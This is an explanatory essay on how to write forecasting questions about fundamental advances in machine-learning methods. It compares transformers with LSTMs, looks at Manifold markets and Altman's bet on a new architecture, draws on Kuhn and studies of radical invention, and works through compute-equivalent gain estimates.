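# Defining measurable milestones for fundamental advances in machine-learning methods

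## What a forecastable milestone is, and why advances in method are hard to pin down

A milestone is an event defined in advance so that people can forecast whether or when it will happen. Most milestones in artificial intelligence (AI) are capability milestones, which concern what a system can do, such as reaching a given score on a test. Others are method milestones, which concern how people build or train systems. The best-known advance in method is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it.

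A forecast of the next fundamental advance in machine-learning methods would help people planning around AI, because a better method can improve systems without extra hardware. But nobody can score the forecast until someone has defined what would count as an advance, which is harder than it looks.

### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline, resolution criteria and a resolver. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. The resolver is the person, panel or rule that applies those criteria.

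FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to a forecasting tool that runs on AI agents, uses the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" to show what goes wrong without proper criteria. "Expand" could mean that the driverless-taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these events happen months apart. If one forecaster gives 80% for a certain year and another gives 20%, they may agree entirely about Waymo's plans and differ only about what "expand" means.

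The usual check on a question's wording is the clairvoyant test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but could not read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. The guidelines page *‘Operationalizable’ questions* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's version of the test and gives examples of questions too vague to pass, such as whether the United States will decline as a world power. A clairvoyant who saw every election, war and trade figure of the next fifty years would still have to ask what "decline" means.

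Wording matters even when nobody disputes what a question means. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, argues that how a question is asked largely determines how much information its forecasts carry. Each question also yields only one outcome, so a forecaster's track record builds up slowly, and a question that ends in an argument over its meaning adds nothing to that record.

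A good resolver can fix some of these problems, and forecasters have tried giving technical cases to specialists. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council invited prediction platforms to submit requests through an online form, and promised to say within a week whether it could take a case. The form's sample request, "Comparison of NLP benchmarks" (natural language processing), suggests the kind of judgement platforms might want to hand over. But even a panel of experts in neural networks would need to know what a question's author meant by "breakthrough".

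### Architecture, learning method and training compute

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, the calculation takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program runs the network over a great deal of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of success is the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39.

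A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. The learning method is how the network's parameters get their values, including the training data, the target and the rule for adjusting them. Researchers can change either without changing the other. For example, they can train the same transformer to predict the next token, or train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards whole answers when they are correct.

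Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. For a transformer there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers can compare methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same loss.

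### How LSTMs and transformers work

Before the transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM goes through a text one token at a time and carries along a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At step *t* it updates the memory *c* like this:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here gₜ is new content, which the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The gates fₜ and iₜ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step. The network keeps the old memory where the forget gate fₜ is near 1 and erases it where fₜ is near 0. The input gate iₜ sets how much new content enters the memory, and another gate controls how much of the memory the network outputs.

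This layout creates two difficulties. Step 500 can't begin until step 499 is finished, but the chips used to train networks (graphics processors, or GPUs) are fast because they do thousands of calculations at the same time. Information from the third token must also last through 497 updates of the memory to affect the 500th.

Attention is an operation that lets each position in a text draw on other positions directly, however far away they are. For every token the network produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* that it may look at:

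score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output at position *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* gives the example of "bark", which can mean a dog's sound or a tree's covering depending on the surrounding words. If the scores for "dog", "loud" and "the" are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new list of numbers for "bark" comes mostly from the value for "dog".

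A transformer stacks many layers of attention, each followed by a small network that processes every position separately. Because it has no recurrence, a GPU can process all positions of a training text in parallel within each layer, although the trained model still generates its answers one token at a time. Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, attributes the transformer's success to this fit with the hardware and says any theoretical beauty in attention had little to do with it.

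The transformer compares every position with every other, so a text of *n* tokens needs on the order of *n*² attention scores, and doubling the text roughly quadruples that number. While generating text, the model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of a million tokens, Dubach puts that store at roughly 320 gigabytes, more than most hardware can hold. An LSTM's memory stays the same size however long the text is. The transformer is therefore better than the LSTM in some respects and worse in others, and the measurements will have to determine the size of the gain.

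The border between transformers and recurrent networks is less sharp than the textbook contrast suggests. *Attention as an RNN* (Feng et al., 2024) shows that attention can be described as a special kind of recurrent network, and transformers as variants of that family. Since even such a famous change of architecture looks like a variation under one mathematical description, a forecast about a "new architecture" needs to define the term.

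### Reading off a score, or judging a change

People can usually look up whether a capability milestone has been met. If the question is "Will a model score 90% on this test by the end of next year?", they may dispute how to run the test or whether the model had seen the questions before, but the resolver doesn't have to judge how the model works internally. To resolve a method milestone, the resolver has to judge what changed and how much it mattered.

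Both sorts occur in one case from August 2026. The company Pathway described a model, BDH-CQ, with only 150 million parameters, and called its architecture "post-transformer". According to Live Science, it solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark from 2019. OpenAI's small model GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, did slightly better at roughly eleven times the cost. If someone had asked beforehand whether a model of BDH-CQ's size would pass 25%, the resolver could have answered by comparing two numbers, assuming that the criteria accept a company's own measurements.

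Now suppose the question had been whether a successor to the transformer would appear by August 2026. The score hardly helps answer it, because many models do much better on the same puzzles, as Live Science also reports. The claim therefore has to rest on the architecture and the saving. But the cost of a puzzle depends on the model's size and training as well as its architecture. To credit the architecture, a resolver would want to compare the model with a transformer of similar size and the same training, and would then have to decide how large a saving is enough. Pathway's own label doesn't resolve the question, since a company can call its model whatever it likes.

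### A real question: the next paradigm after reasoning

People bet on method milestones on Manifold, a website where users trade play money on the outcomes of questions. Manifold's own *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* is about large language models (LLMs). The precedent in its description is OpenAI's move from the GPT models, which predict the next token, to its "o-series" of reasoning models. The next paradigm must be a significant advance and "different in some way". Smarter models and larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would not count, and multimodality (handling images or sound) "mostly" would not. Something on the order of a near-infinite context window or an autonomous agent API (a programming interface to an AI that acts by itself) would count. Manifold resolves the question itself and calls it fuzzy in the description.

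At one point traders gave 33% to a release during 2025, 42% to 2026, 21% to 2027 and 5% to anything later (the figures are rounded). A neighbouring market on whether a new paradigm would come by the end of the year stood at 32%. This looks like a settled opinion, but nobody can tell from the prices whether the traders were forecasting the same event. Two resolvers, both honest and both well informed, could disagree on at least these points:

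- Whether the advance has to be one of method. The o-series was mainly a change in learning method, and OpenAI announced no new architecture with it. A near-infinite context window, however, is a capability, and an agent API is a product. Somebody could build either from existing parts.
- How big "significant" is. There is no number, and the exclusion of smarter models makes matters worse, because a smarter model is just what one would expect a better method to produce.
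- Where a larger context window, which does not count, turns into a near-infinite one, which does. Is ten million tokens enough? A hundred million?
- What "mostly" lets through. A trader on Manifold asked about a model whose predictions of text improve when it trains on more video. The description has no answer to that.
- Whether the thing had already happened. In 2025 companies were selling agents that wrote and ran code by themselves, and a generous resolver could have called that the autonomous agent of the description.
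- How new the idea must be. One trader's candidates were models that reason in internal numbers instead of words and models that keep updating themselves. Researchers had been working on both for years, so a resolver must decide whether the first paper matters or the first version that works well.
- What "released" means. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, its first commercial success. Manifold's answers come in half-years.
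- Whose word counts. A laboratory may announce a new paradigm that its rivals regard as an old one with better marketing.

This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a lively question in a play-money market, but it makes the market a weak measure of anyone's expectations, because a trader has to forecast both AI research and how Manifold will later interpret its own description. A better measure is another Manifold market, trading at 50%, on whether a state-of-the-art language model that is "NOT based on next raw token prediction" will exist before 2029. "State-of-the-art" and "based on" are still open to argument, but the wording at least refers to a mechanism that a resolver could inspect.

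### Altman's bet on another architecture

On 14 February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the opening of TreeHacks, a student programming contest at Stanford. He said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", as Dubach quotes him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus links to the video and transcribes the sentence almost identically in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The Stanford Daily's first-hand report, *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), omits the remark, so the recording is the best evidence for it.

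Marcus reads the remark as Altman conceding that scaling, which means giving existing designs more data and compute, will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board. The remark does not go that far, because someone can expect a great deal from today's architecture and still bet on a better one. According to one viewer's notes on the recording, it came in an answer about which part of AI is as undervalued today as OpenAI was in 2016, and Altman added that models are finally smart enough to help with such research. The Stanford Daily reports that, on the same evening, he told students then in their second year that they would graduate into a world with AGI. At a later Stanford talk, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held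 AI back*.

OpenAI is also hiring for the search. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI (Huxiu, *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人*, 2026). Google had paid about $2.7 billion two years earlier for a deal that brought him and part of his start-up's team back. His move suggests that OpenAI takes the search seriously, but it is only weak evidence that there is something to find.

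As a forecasting question, the remark has one real advantage over Manifold's market. It contains a yardstick. "As large a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs" refers to something that happened and that researchers can go back and measure, whereas "significant" refers to nothing in particular. It lacks almost everything else. Altman gave no deadline, no unit for the gain and no judge. A clairvoyant who could see every network that anyone will train before 2040 would have to come back with questions, and a definition has to answer them in advance:

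1. What makes a change fundamental? Altman spoke of an architecture, but the o-series shows that a change in learning method can matter as much to forecasters.
2. How large was the gain of transformers over LSTMs, in what unit, and at what amount of training compute?
3. What happens when parts of the advance are older than the landmark paper, the publication that usually gets the credit? The transformer itself had forerunners.
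4. Where does a modified transformer end and a new architecture begin? Dubach lists several models already in use that mix attention with other ways of processing a sequence, and a resolver could file them on either side.
5. What evidence settles the matter, who judges it, and by what date must the advance exist, and in what form: a paper, a replication by others, or a product that people use?

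## Deciding what makes a change fundamental

What should count as fundamental depends on why someone is asking. A sceptic who doubts that large language models can ever become AGI, and thinks the field needs a new paradigm, wants to know when researchers will find something that works differently. A trick that makes today's models five times cheaper to train is almost irrelevant to her. An economist who tracks the speed of AI research wants to count that saving, whether or not anyone calls it a paradigm. A safety researcher may need yet another definition, because techniques for controlling today's models might fail on a model with a different mechanism, even one that performs no better. If all three rely on a single question, most of them won't learn what they wanted to know.

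### The case for forecasting capabilities alone

One could drop method milestones and ask only about capabilities. AI affects people through what it can do, and a hospital choosing a diagnostic system has little reason to care whether it uses attention. Capability questions are also much easier to score. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a further argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He says that past paradigms let scaling continue after an old method had stopped improving with more compute, so the next one will most likely pick up where LLMs stop and progress at the same rate. If he is right, forecasters should extrapolate from current LLMs and can ignore changes in the underlying methods.

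But that extrapolation assumes that somebody will quickly find a replacement if LLMs stall, which is itself a forecast about methods. Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try out proposals they already have. Someone who expects ten years of confusion disagrees with him about methods, and we can't tell from the capability trend who is right until LLMs stall. Capability scores also combine gains from better ideas with gains from bigger training budgets, and the difference matters a lot once spending levels off.

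Reaching a capability milestone can't settle the dispute about paradigms. If everyone agreed that AGI arrived in 2031 as a language model with a long-term memory and a planning program around it, some people would say that an LLM had reached AGI, while others would say that it stopped being an LLM when the memory was added. Both would have a point, because nobody had defined "new paradigm" in advance.

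A task force of American computer scientists found a similar gap when it looked for successors to today's AI. It required every candidate to describe both ends and means. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often name the capabilities they would like to see, but far less often name a line of research that could credibly produce them. The reply to the capabilities-only view is therefore strong where the cause of progress is in dispute, but weak elsewhere. Someone who just wants to know when AI will write reliable software should forecast that directly.

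### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

People who say that AI needs a new paradigm borrow the word from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962). He pointed to classics such as Newton's *Principia*, which for a time shaped what researchers in a field saw as legitimate problems and methods. These works were unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. The transformer fits this description well because it drew language researchers away from LSTMs and has kept them busy ever since. But the description concerns what researchers do after a work appears, and doesn't include the size of a gain or how a method works.

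It is also only part of what Kuhn meant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "paradigm" in his book. The broadest is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists in their daily work, which he later renamed the "disciplinary matrix". In that sense, the current paradigm of AI might be the practice of training large networks on as much data and compute as one can afford, and a laboratory could replace the transformer without leaving that paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, philosophers disagree about what a Kuhnian revolution would be and whether there has ever been one, so we can hardly expect a resolver to rule on whether machine learning has just had one.

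A deeper problem with letting experts decide is that they may not agree on the standards. Kuhn argued that debates over paradigms are circular because each group defends its paradigm by that paradigm's own standards. Such arguments can persuade, but they can't compel anyone who rejects those standards. In AI, researchers who work on LLMs might judge a new method by its loss after a very large training run, while their critics might judge it by how few examples it needs to learn a new skill.

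His account was about natural sciences such as physics and chemistry. Machine learning is closer to engineering, where rivals can at least run the same test on both machines. This makes the circularity less severe, provided the two sides agree on the test before they know the result. Resolution criteria are a way to get that agreement in advance.

### Radical inventions and tennis rackets

Researchers who study innovation need to identify radical inventions among many patents. Dahlin and Behrens (2005), in *When is an invention really radical?*, propose that a successful radical invention is novel, is unique and has an impact on future technology. An analyst can check the first two conditions before the invention reaches the market, but has to wait to assess the third.

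Of 581 tennis racket patents from 1971 to 2001, six passed this test. Industry experts regard two of them, the oversized racket and the wide-body racket, as radical. Narrowing 581 patents to six is useful, but if the experts would reject the other four, most of the six were false positives. Tennis rackets are also a much simpler field than machine learning.

"Novel" is a weaker condition than it sounds because it also covers inventions that join existing pieces of knowledge nobody had connected before, as Schoenmakers and Duysters (2010) explain in *The technological origins of radical inventions*. They examined 157 patents from a pool of more than 300,000. They expected radical inventions to draw on existing knowledge about as much as other inventions do, but found that radical inventions draw on it more, and across more fields.

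The finding is evidence against disqualifying an advance because its ingredients are old. However, Schoenmakers and Duysters identified radical inventions by how many later patents cited them, so they learned where influential inventions come from. Someone who thinks a radical invention must work in a new way can accept all their data and still disagree.

Uniqueness is harder to apply to AI, and a definition for machine learning can omit it. Taken literally, it would exclude an idea that two laboratories discovered in the same month, even though the idea would be no less fundamental.

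### Five criteria a resolver could apply

From these sources and from the disputes about AI one can put together five candidate criteria. Each needs a form that a resolver can check:

1. Difference in mechanism: the new method uses an operation, a training target or a rule for adjusting parameters that the older method lacks, and a specialist can describe the difference without mentioning performance.
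2. Size of gain: the new method matches the older one's performance with at most a stated fraction of the training compute.
3. Breadth across tasks: the gain appears on a stated number of different kinds of task from a list that the question's author fixed beforehand.
4. Later work: by a stated date, a stated share of leading systems use the method or a descendant of it.
5. Necessity: if developers take the method out of a later system and retrain the system with the same compute, it can no longer do what made it notable.

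*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) gives the clearest account of the idea behind the mechanism criterion. Arthur studied radically novel technologies such as radar, the turbojet and the polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA). He argues that invention links a need with an effect that can satisfy it, and that inventors have to look for a new principle when existing methods are not good enough. A turbojet propels an aircraft by a different principle from a piston engine, however much the piston engine is improved. The transformer's attention differs from the LSTM's running memory in a similar way.

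A resolver can apply this criterion on the day a paper comes out, while the method is still small and weak. But the criterion doesn't measure usefulness. Researchers regularly publish new operations, and most of them don't turn out to be useful.

The work that presents attention as a kind of recurrent network showed that the answer also depends on the level of description. Jensen and colleagues ask that a research paradigm be bounded, meaning that some projects fit it and others don't, but their six candidates for the next revolution are at quite different levels. Neuromorphic AI is partly about chips that imitate neurons, while multi-agent AI could consist entirely of ordinary transformers sending each other messages. The other candidates are neuro-symbolic, embodied, human-centered and quantum AI, and Jensen and colleagues say that the six overlap. A question writer therefore has to specify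 whether the difference must be in the network, the training, the hardware or the way people combine finished models.

Economists judge a change by the size of the gain it produces. This criterion includes improvements that nobody would call a paradigm, which may add up to a larger gain than the famous ones. Schoenmakers and Duysters concede that incremental inventions might be a principal source of measured productivity growth. However, the result can depend on when the gain is measured. A new method is often compared with an old one that thousands of people have spent years tuning, so it can perform worse at first even if it later proves better. A single number also hides trade-offs, such as when a method makes training more efficient but needs more memory when people use the model.

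A breadth requirement would rule out methods that help with only one kind of task. Pathway, for example, would have to show that its puzzle-solving model's saving extends beyond puzzles. The criterion has some historical support, as Jensen and colleagues say that each earlier paradigm of AI, such as symbolic processing or statistical machine learning, produced a series of transformative applications. But it would also exclude a method that does a single thing no other method can do. A good way for models to keep learning after release might leave most test scores unchanged, and many people would still call it the breakthrough of the decade.

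The requirement that a change influence later work comes from Dahlin and Behrens's third condition and, more loosely, from Kuhn's lasting group of followers. It is the best protection against hype, because a company can't make its rivals adopt a method it has announced as revolutionary. Citation counts are one imperfect way to measure this influence. The requirement also forces the resolver to wait, which is a problem when a question must be resolved by a fixed date. Jensen and colleagues say that successors to a dominant paradigm are often obvious only in retrospect. Adoption can also reflect convenience, since developers may prefer one method over an equally good one because it suits the chips they already own.

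When people say that AGI *needs* a new paradigm, they usually have necessity in mind. Schoenmakers and Duysters similarly describe radical inventions as ones without which later incremental inventions would not have been possible. Researchers can test necessity with an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to see how much performance depends on it. But if two methods do the same job equally well, developers can swap one for the other, so neither is necessary. Necessity also depends on the compute budget, because an older method might achieve the same result with a hundred times the compute. The statement above therefore fixes the compute, but this makes necessity more similar to the size of gain than it first appears.

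### How far back does the common ancestor lie?

Alexander has another way to say how fundamental a change is. Astral Codex Ten lists these landmark discoveries on the road to modern LLMs:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with layers between input and output
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
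- 2022: chatbots and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers)
- 2024: chain of thought and test-time compute, which let a model work through a problem at length before it answers

Alexander treats the list as a family tree. A model such as Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot, but only a very distant one with other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron. Whether AGI needs a new paradigm then depends on where the branch leading to AGI splits off. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He says that the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun would put the split after deep learning but before LLMs, and that Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

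The tree improves on the bare word "paradigm", because it makes sceptics say how much they think has to go. Alexander then attaches dates to it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

t / (T + t)

which is 50% when *t* = *T* and 25% when *t* is a third of *T*. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote and deep learning sixteen. That gives even odds of an equally large advance within nine and sixteen years respectively, and a 25% chance within three and about five. He concludes that even someone who believes a new paradigm is necessary can't safely assume that AGI is far away.

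This works quite well as a warning against complacency, but his own list shows that it is unreliable as a forecast. In 2009 the latest landmark was 42 years old, so the rule would have given a median wait of 42 more years, but the next landmark came a year later. In 2018 the rule would have given a median wait of one year. A defender can say that the errors even out and that the rule is only for people who know nothing else, but the list itself contains other information. Deep learning came 43 years after the previous landmark, and if an advance of that size takes as long again, the next one will arrive around 2053.

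Alexander's answer to such worries is that the number of AI researchers has grown enormously, which should offset the difficulty of finding new ideas. That may well be true, but then the argument depends on the growth in researchers rather than on Lindy's law. The dates also depend on which advances are listed. The list leaves out backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter, which became widely known in the 1980s. Including it would split the 43-year gap in two.

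His argument also has an internal tension. He says leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling LLMs still improves results. If so, the wait for the next paradigm depends mainly on when scaling stalls, and knowing the transformer's age does little to help us predict that.

The most serious objection to using Alexander's tree as a definition is that methods merge as well as branch. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* argues that LLMs lack some "secret sauce" but that AGI will probably be an LLM with extra parts, not a new paradigm. On Alexander's tree, such a system would share a very recent ancestor, an LLM, with today's chatbots. Yet the extra parts could work by a principle nobody had used before, and the system could be useless without them. Marcus's hybrid raises the same problem because it has two parents. The age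 of a common ancestor measures how much a new system has kept from the old ones, not how much it has added.

The brain's similarity to artificial networks gives some reason to expect AGI to use networks of some kind, but much less reason to expect the current kind. Unlike ordinary computer programs, both consist of many connected units that change their connections as they learn. But it is uncertain how closely the brain's way of learning resembles backpropagation.

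A question's author can keep the useful part of the tree by naming what the new system must lack and what it must add. For LeCun's view, the condition might be that the system is a deep neural network that isn't trained mainly to predict the next token. For Marcus's, it might be that the system has a part that applies written rules to symbols, and that the system fails its main task when developers remove that part.

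### A gain without a new mechanism

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. Training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, as does a model with 50 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. According to the DeepMind findings, the smaller model should have the lower loss.

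This was a real advance, but it fails the mechanism criterion completely because the network, the training target and the rule for adjusting parameters all stayed the same. Only two numbers changed. It passes on size of gain unless the threshold is high. It passes on breadth, at least within language, because the better-balanced model improved on a wide range of tests, and on later work, because other developers applied the lesson when planning their own models. It fails on necessity because a developer who went back to the old balance would get a somewhat worse model that could still do much the same things.

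The economist should therefore count the rebalancing but the sceptic shouldn't, so a definition that gives them both the same answer is wrong for one of them.

### All, any or points

A question's author still has to say how the criteria combine. The table compares four rules on the rebalancing and on two invented cases. The first invented case is a new operation that brings no gain. The second is a new architecture, a year old, with a large gain shown only on text so far. Few systems use it, and nobody has run the ablations.

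| Case | Criteria passed | All five required | Any one enough | Three of five | Mechanism and size required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rebalancing | Size, breadth, later work | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New operation without a gain | Mechanism | No | Yes | No | No |
| Young architecture with a large gain | Mechanism, size | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the author requires all five conditions, a "yes" will mean a great deal, but it will come late. The transformer would have failed at first, while other researchers were still finding out what else it could do. Dahlin and Behrens also require every condition, but they apply them at different times, so an invention can count as potentially radical before anyone knows its influence. A forecasting question can likewise set one date for identifying a candidate and a later one for confirming it.

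If any single criterion is enough, nearly everything qualifies, and the milestone has already been reached many times. A points system that requires three of the five criteria accepts the rebalancing and rejects the young architecture, which is surely the wrong result for anyone interested in new architectures. Size, breadth and later work tend to come together because people try a method with a large gain on more tasks, and then more people adopt it, so a points system counts the same success up to three times. Requiring four criteria excludes the rebalancing, but the young architecture then takes even longer to qualify.

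The choice of rule can affect a forecast more than any opinion about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a future method a 70% chance of passing each of the five criteria and treats them as independent. The method then has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of passing all five, an 84% chance of passing at least three, and a 99.8% chance of passing at least one. The criteria overlap, so the true figures would be closer together, but the same beliefs would still produce very different forecasts under different rules.

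The purpose of a milestone should decide which criteria are required, and the others can serve as supporting evidence. The sceptic should require a different mechanism and evidence that later systems would fail without it. The economist should require a gain of a stated size, plus some breadth so that a trick for a single benchmark doesn't count. Altman's bet on another architecture more or less specifies its own criteria, since it requires a different mechanism within the network and a gain of a given size. He didn't say that later systems would fail without the new architecture. A second rebalancing would not win his bet however much compute it saved, and neither would a new architecture with half the required gain.

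## Measuring how large an advance is

Altman's remark compares one gain with another, so a resolver needs a unit that can measure both. Test scores are a poor unit because equal improvements in accuracy can differ a lot in difficulty, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all the remaining errors, while a rise from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half. Hernandez and Brown therefore hold performance constant and measure how much training compute each method needs to reach it.

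Compute-equivalent gain measures an advance as the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an older method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a newer one needs 10¹⁹, the newer method has a gain of 10. The measure is harder to use when the gain varies with the compute budget, as it probably does for the transformer.

### Deriving the gain from two loss curves

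If an old method reaches some loss with compute C and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), the gain at C is f(C). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function of C because it can change with the compute budget.

The function follows from two curves. A language model's loss never falls to zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The part that no model can remove is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. In experiments, the reducible loss usually falls roughly as a power of training compute:

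old method: reducible loss = a × C^(−α)

new method: reducible loss = b × C^(−β)

The exponents α and β determine how quickly each method improves with more compute. The new method has to match the old one's loss with compute C/f, so:

b × (C/f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Dividing by b and raising both sides to the power −1/β gives:

C/f = (a/b)^(−1/β) × C^(α/β)

and therefore:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

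If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every compute budget. Otherwise the gain changes with compute, and the method is scale-dependent. The gain grows with compute if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller. A method whose gain shrinks may look good in a small experiment but be useless in a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues publish the curves they fitted to their own experiments. For the LSTM, a is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For a modern transformer, b is 86.2 and β is 0.093. Putting these into the formula gives:

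f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

On these curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP has a reducible loss of about 2.9. A transformer reaches the same loss with about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the gain is about 14. The gain is about 50 when the LSTM uses 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 340 when it uses 10²² FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain, even though the two exponents differ by only 0.026.

### Where the gains of the past decade came from

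Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as 22,000 times more compute would have. To find out which inventions produced that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the same web text: a plain LSTM with one layer, a "retro" transformer with components from around 2017, and a modern transformer. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million, while today's systems have billions. For each kind, they tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and then fitted a curve to the lowest losses at each level of compute.

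Gundlach and colleagues also ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. Most gains were below a factor of two. A newer activation function (a simple non-linear step inside the network) gave a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding the order of tokens gave 1.44. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from LSTM to early transformer, predicts a combined factor of 21.7. But when they compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, they measured only 7.9.

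Their explanation is that old parts can work badly in new surroundings. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping old parts into the modern car one at a time would overstate how much each new part contributes. A resolver therefore can't decide whether a method has reached a threshold by multiplying the gains from several papers; somebody has to measure the whole method.

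The gain of 7.9 is for a fairly high loss, 5.3, which even their small models could reach. At a loss of 4.4, the gain was 29. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was on the trend for notable models in 2023, they estimate a gain of 352.

The factor of 352 is for a transformer with a poor balance between parameters and training text. Correcting the balance, as DeepMind recommended in 2022, adds a further factor of 3.7. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. Under DeepMind's rule, which researchers call Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained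 to test it, both would grow by roughly the same factor, about 3.2.

To estimate the gain from rebalancing, Gundlach and colleagues assume DeepMind's loss formula is correct and apply it to both allocations. They find a gain of a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. Ho and colleagues separately calculate similar gains of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and 4 for models on the scale of Google's PaLM (2022). Kaplan's mistake therefore wasted almost no compute at small budgets, but the waste grew with the budget. Nobody knows how many developers followed his rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

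Gundlach and colleagues add a factor of 2.6 from smaller improvements, for a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. They use logarithms to divide this total among its causes because the gains multiply. The transformer and the rebalancing together account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88%. The transformer alone accounts for 72%.

### Why published estimates range from 7 to 352

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a gain of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but Gundlach and colleagues say that Ho and colleagues found a gain of 60. The 60 is probably Hernandez and Brown's result for translation, credited to the wrong authors. Just before giving their own estimate, Ho and colleagues mention that Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 61 for a 2017 transformer over Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014.

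Such a number means little without the baseline it was measured against. Hernandez and Brown found only a ninefold gain for the transformer over Google's 2016 translation system, which was also built on LSTMs but was more advanced than Seq2Seq.

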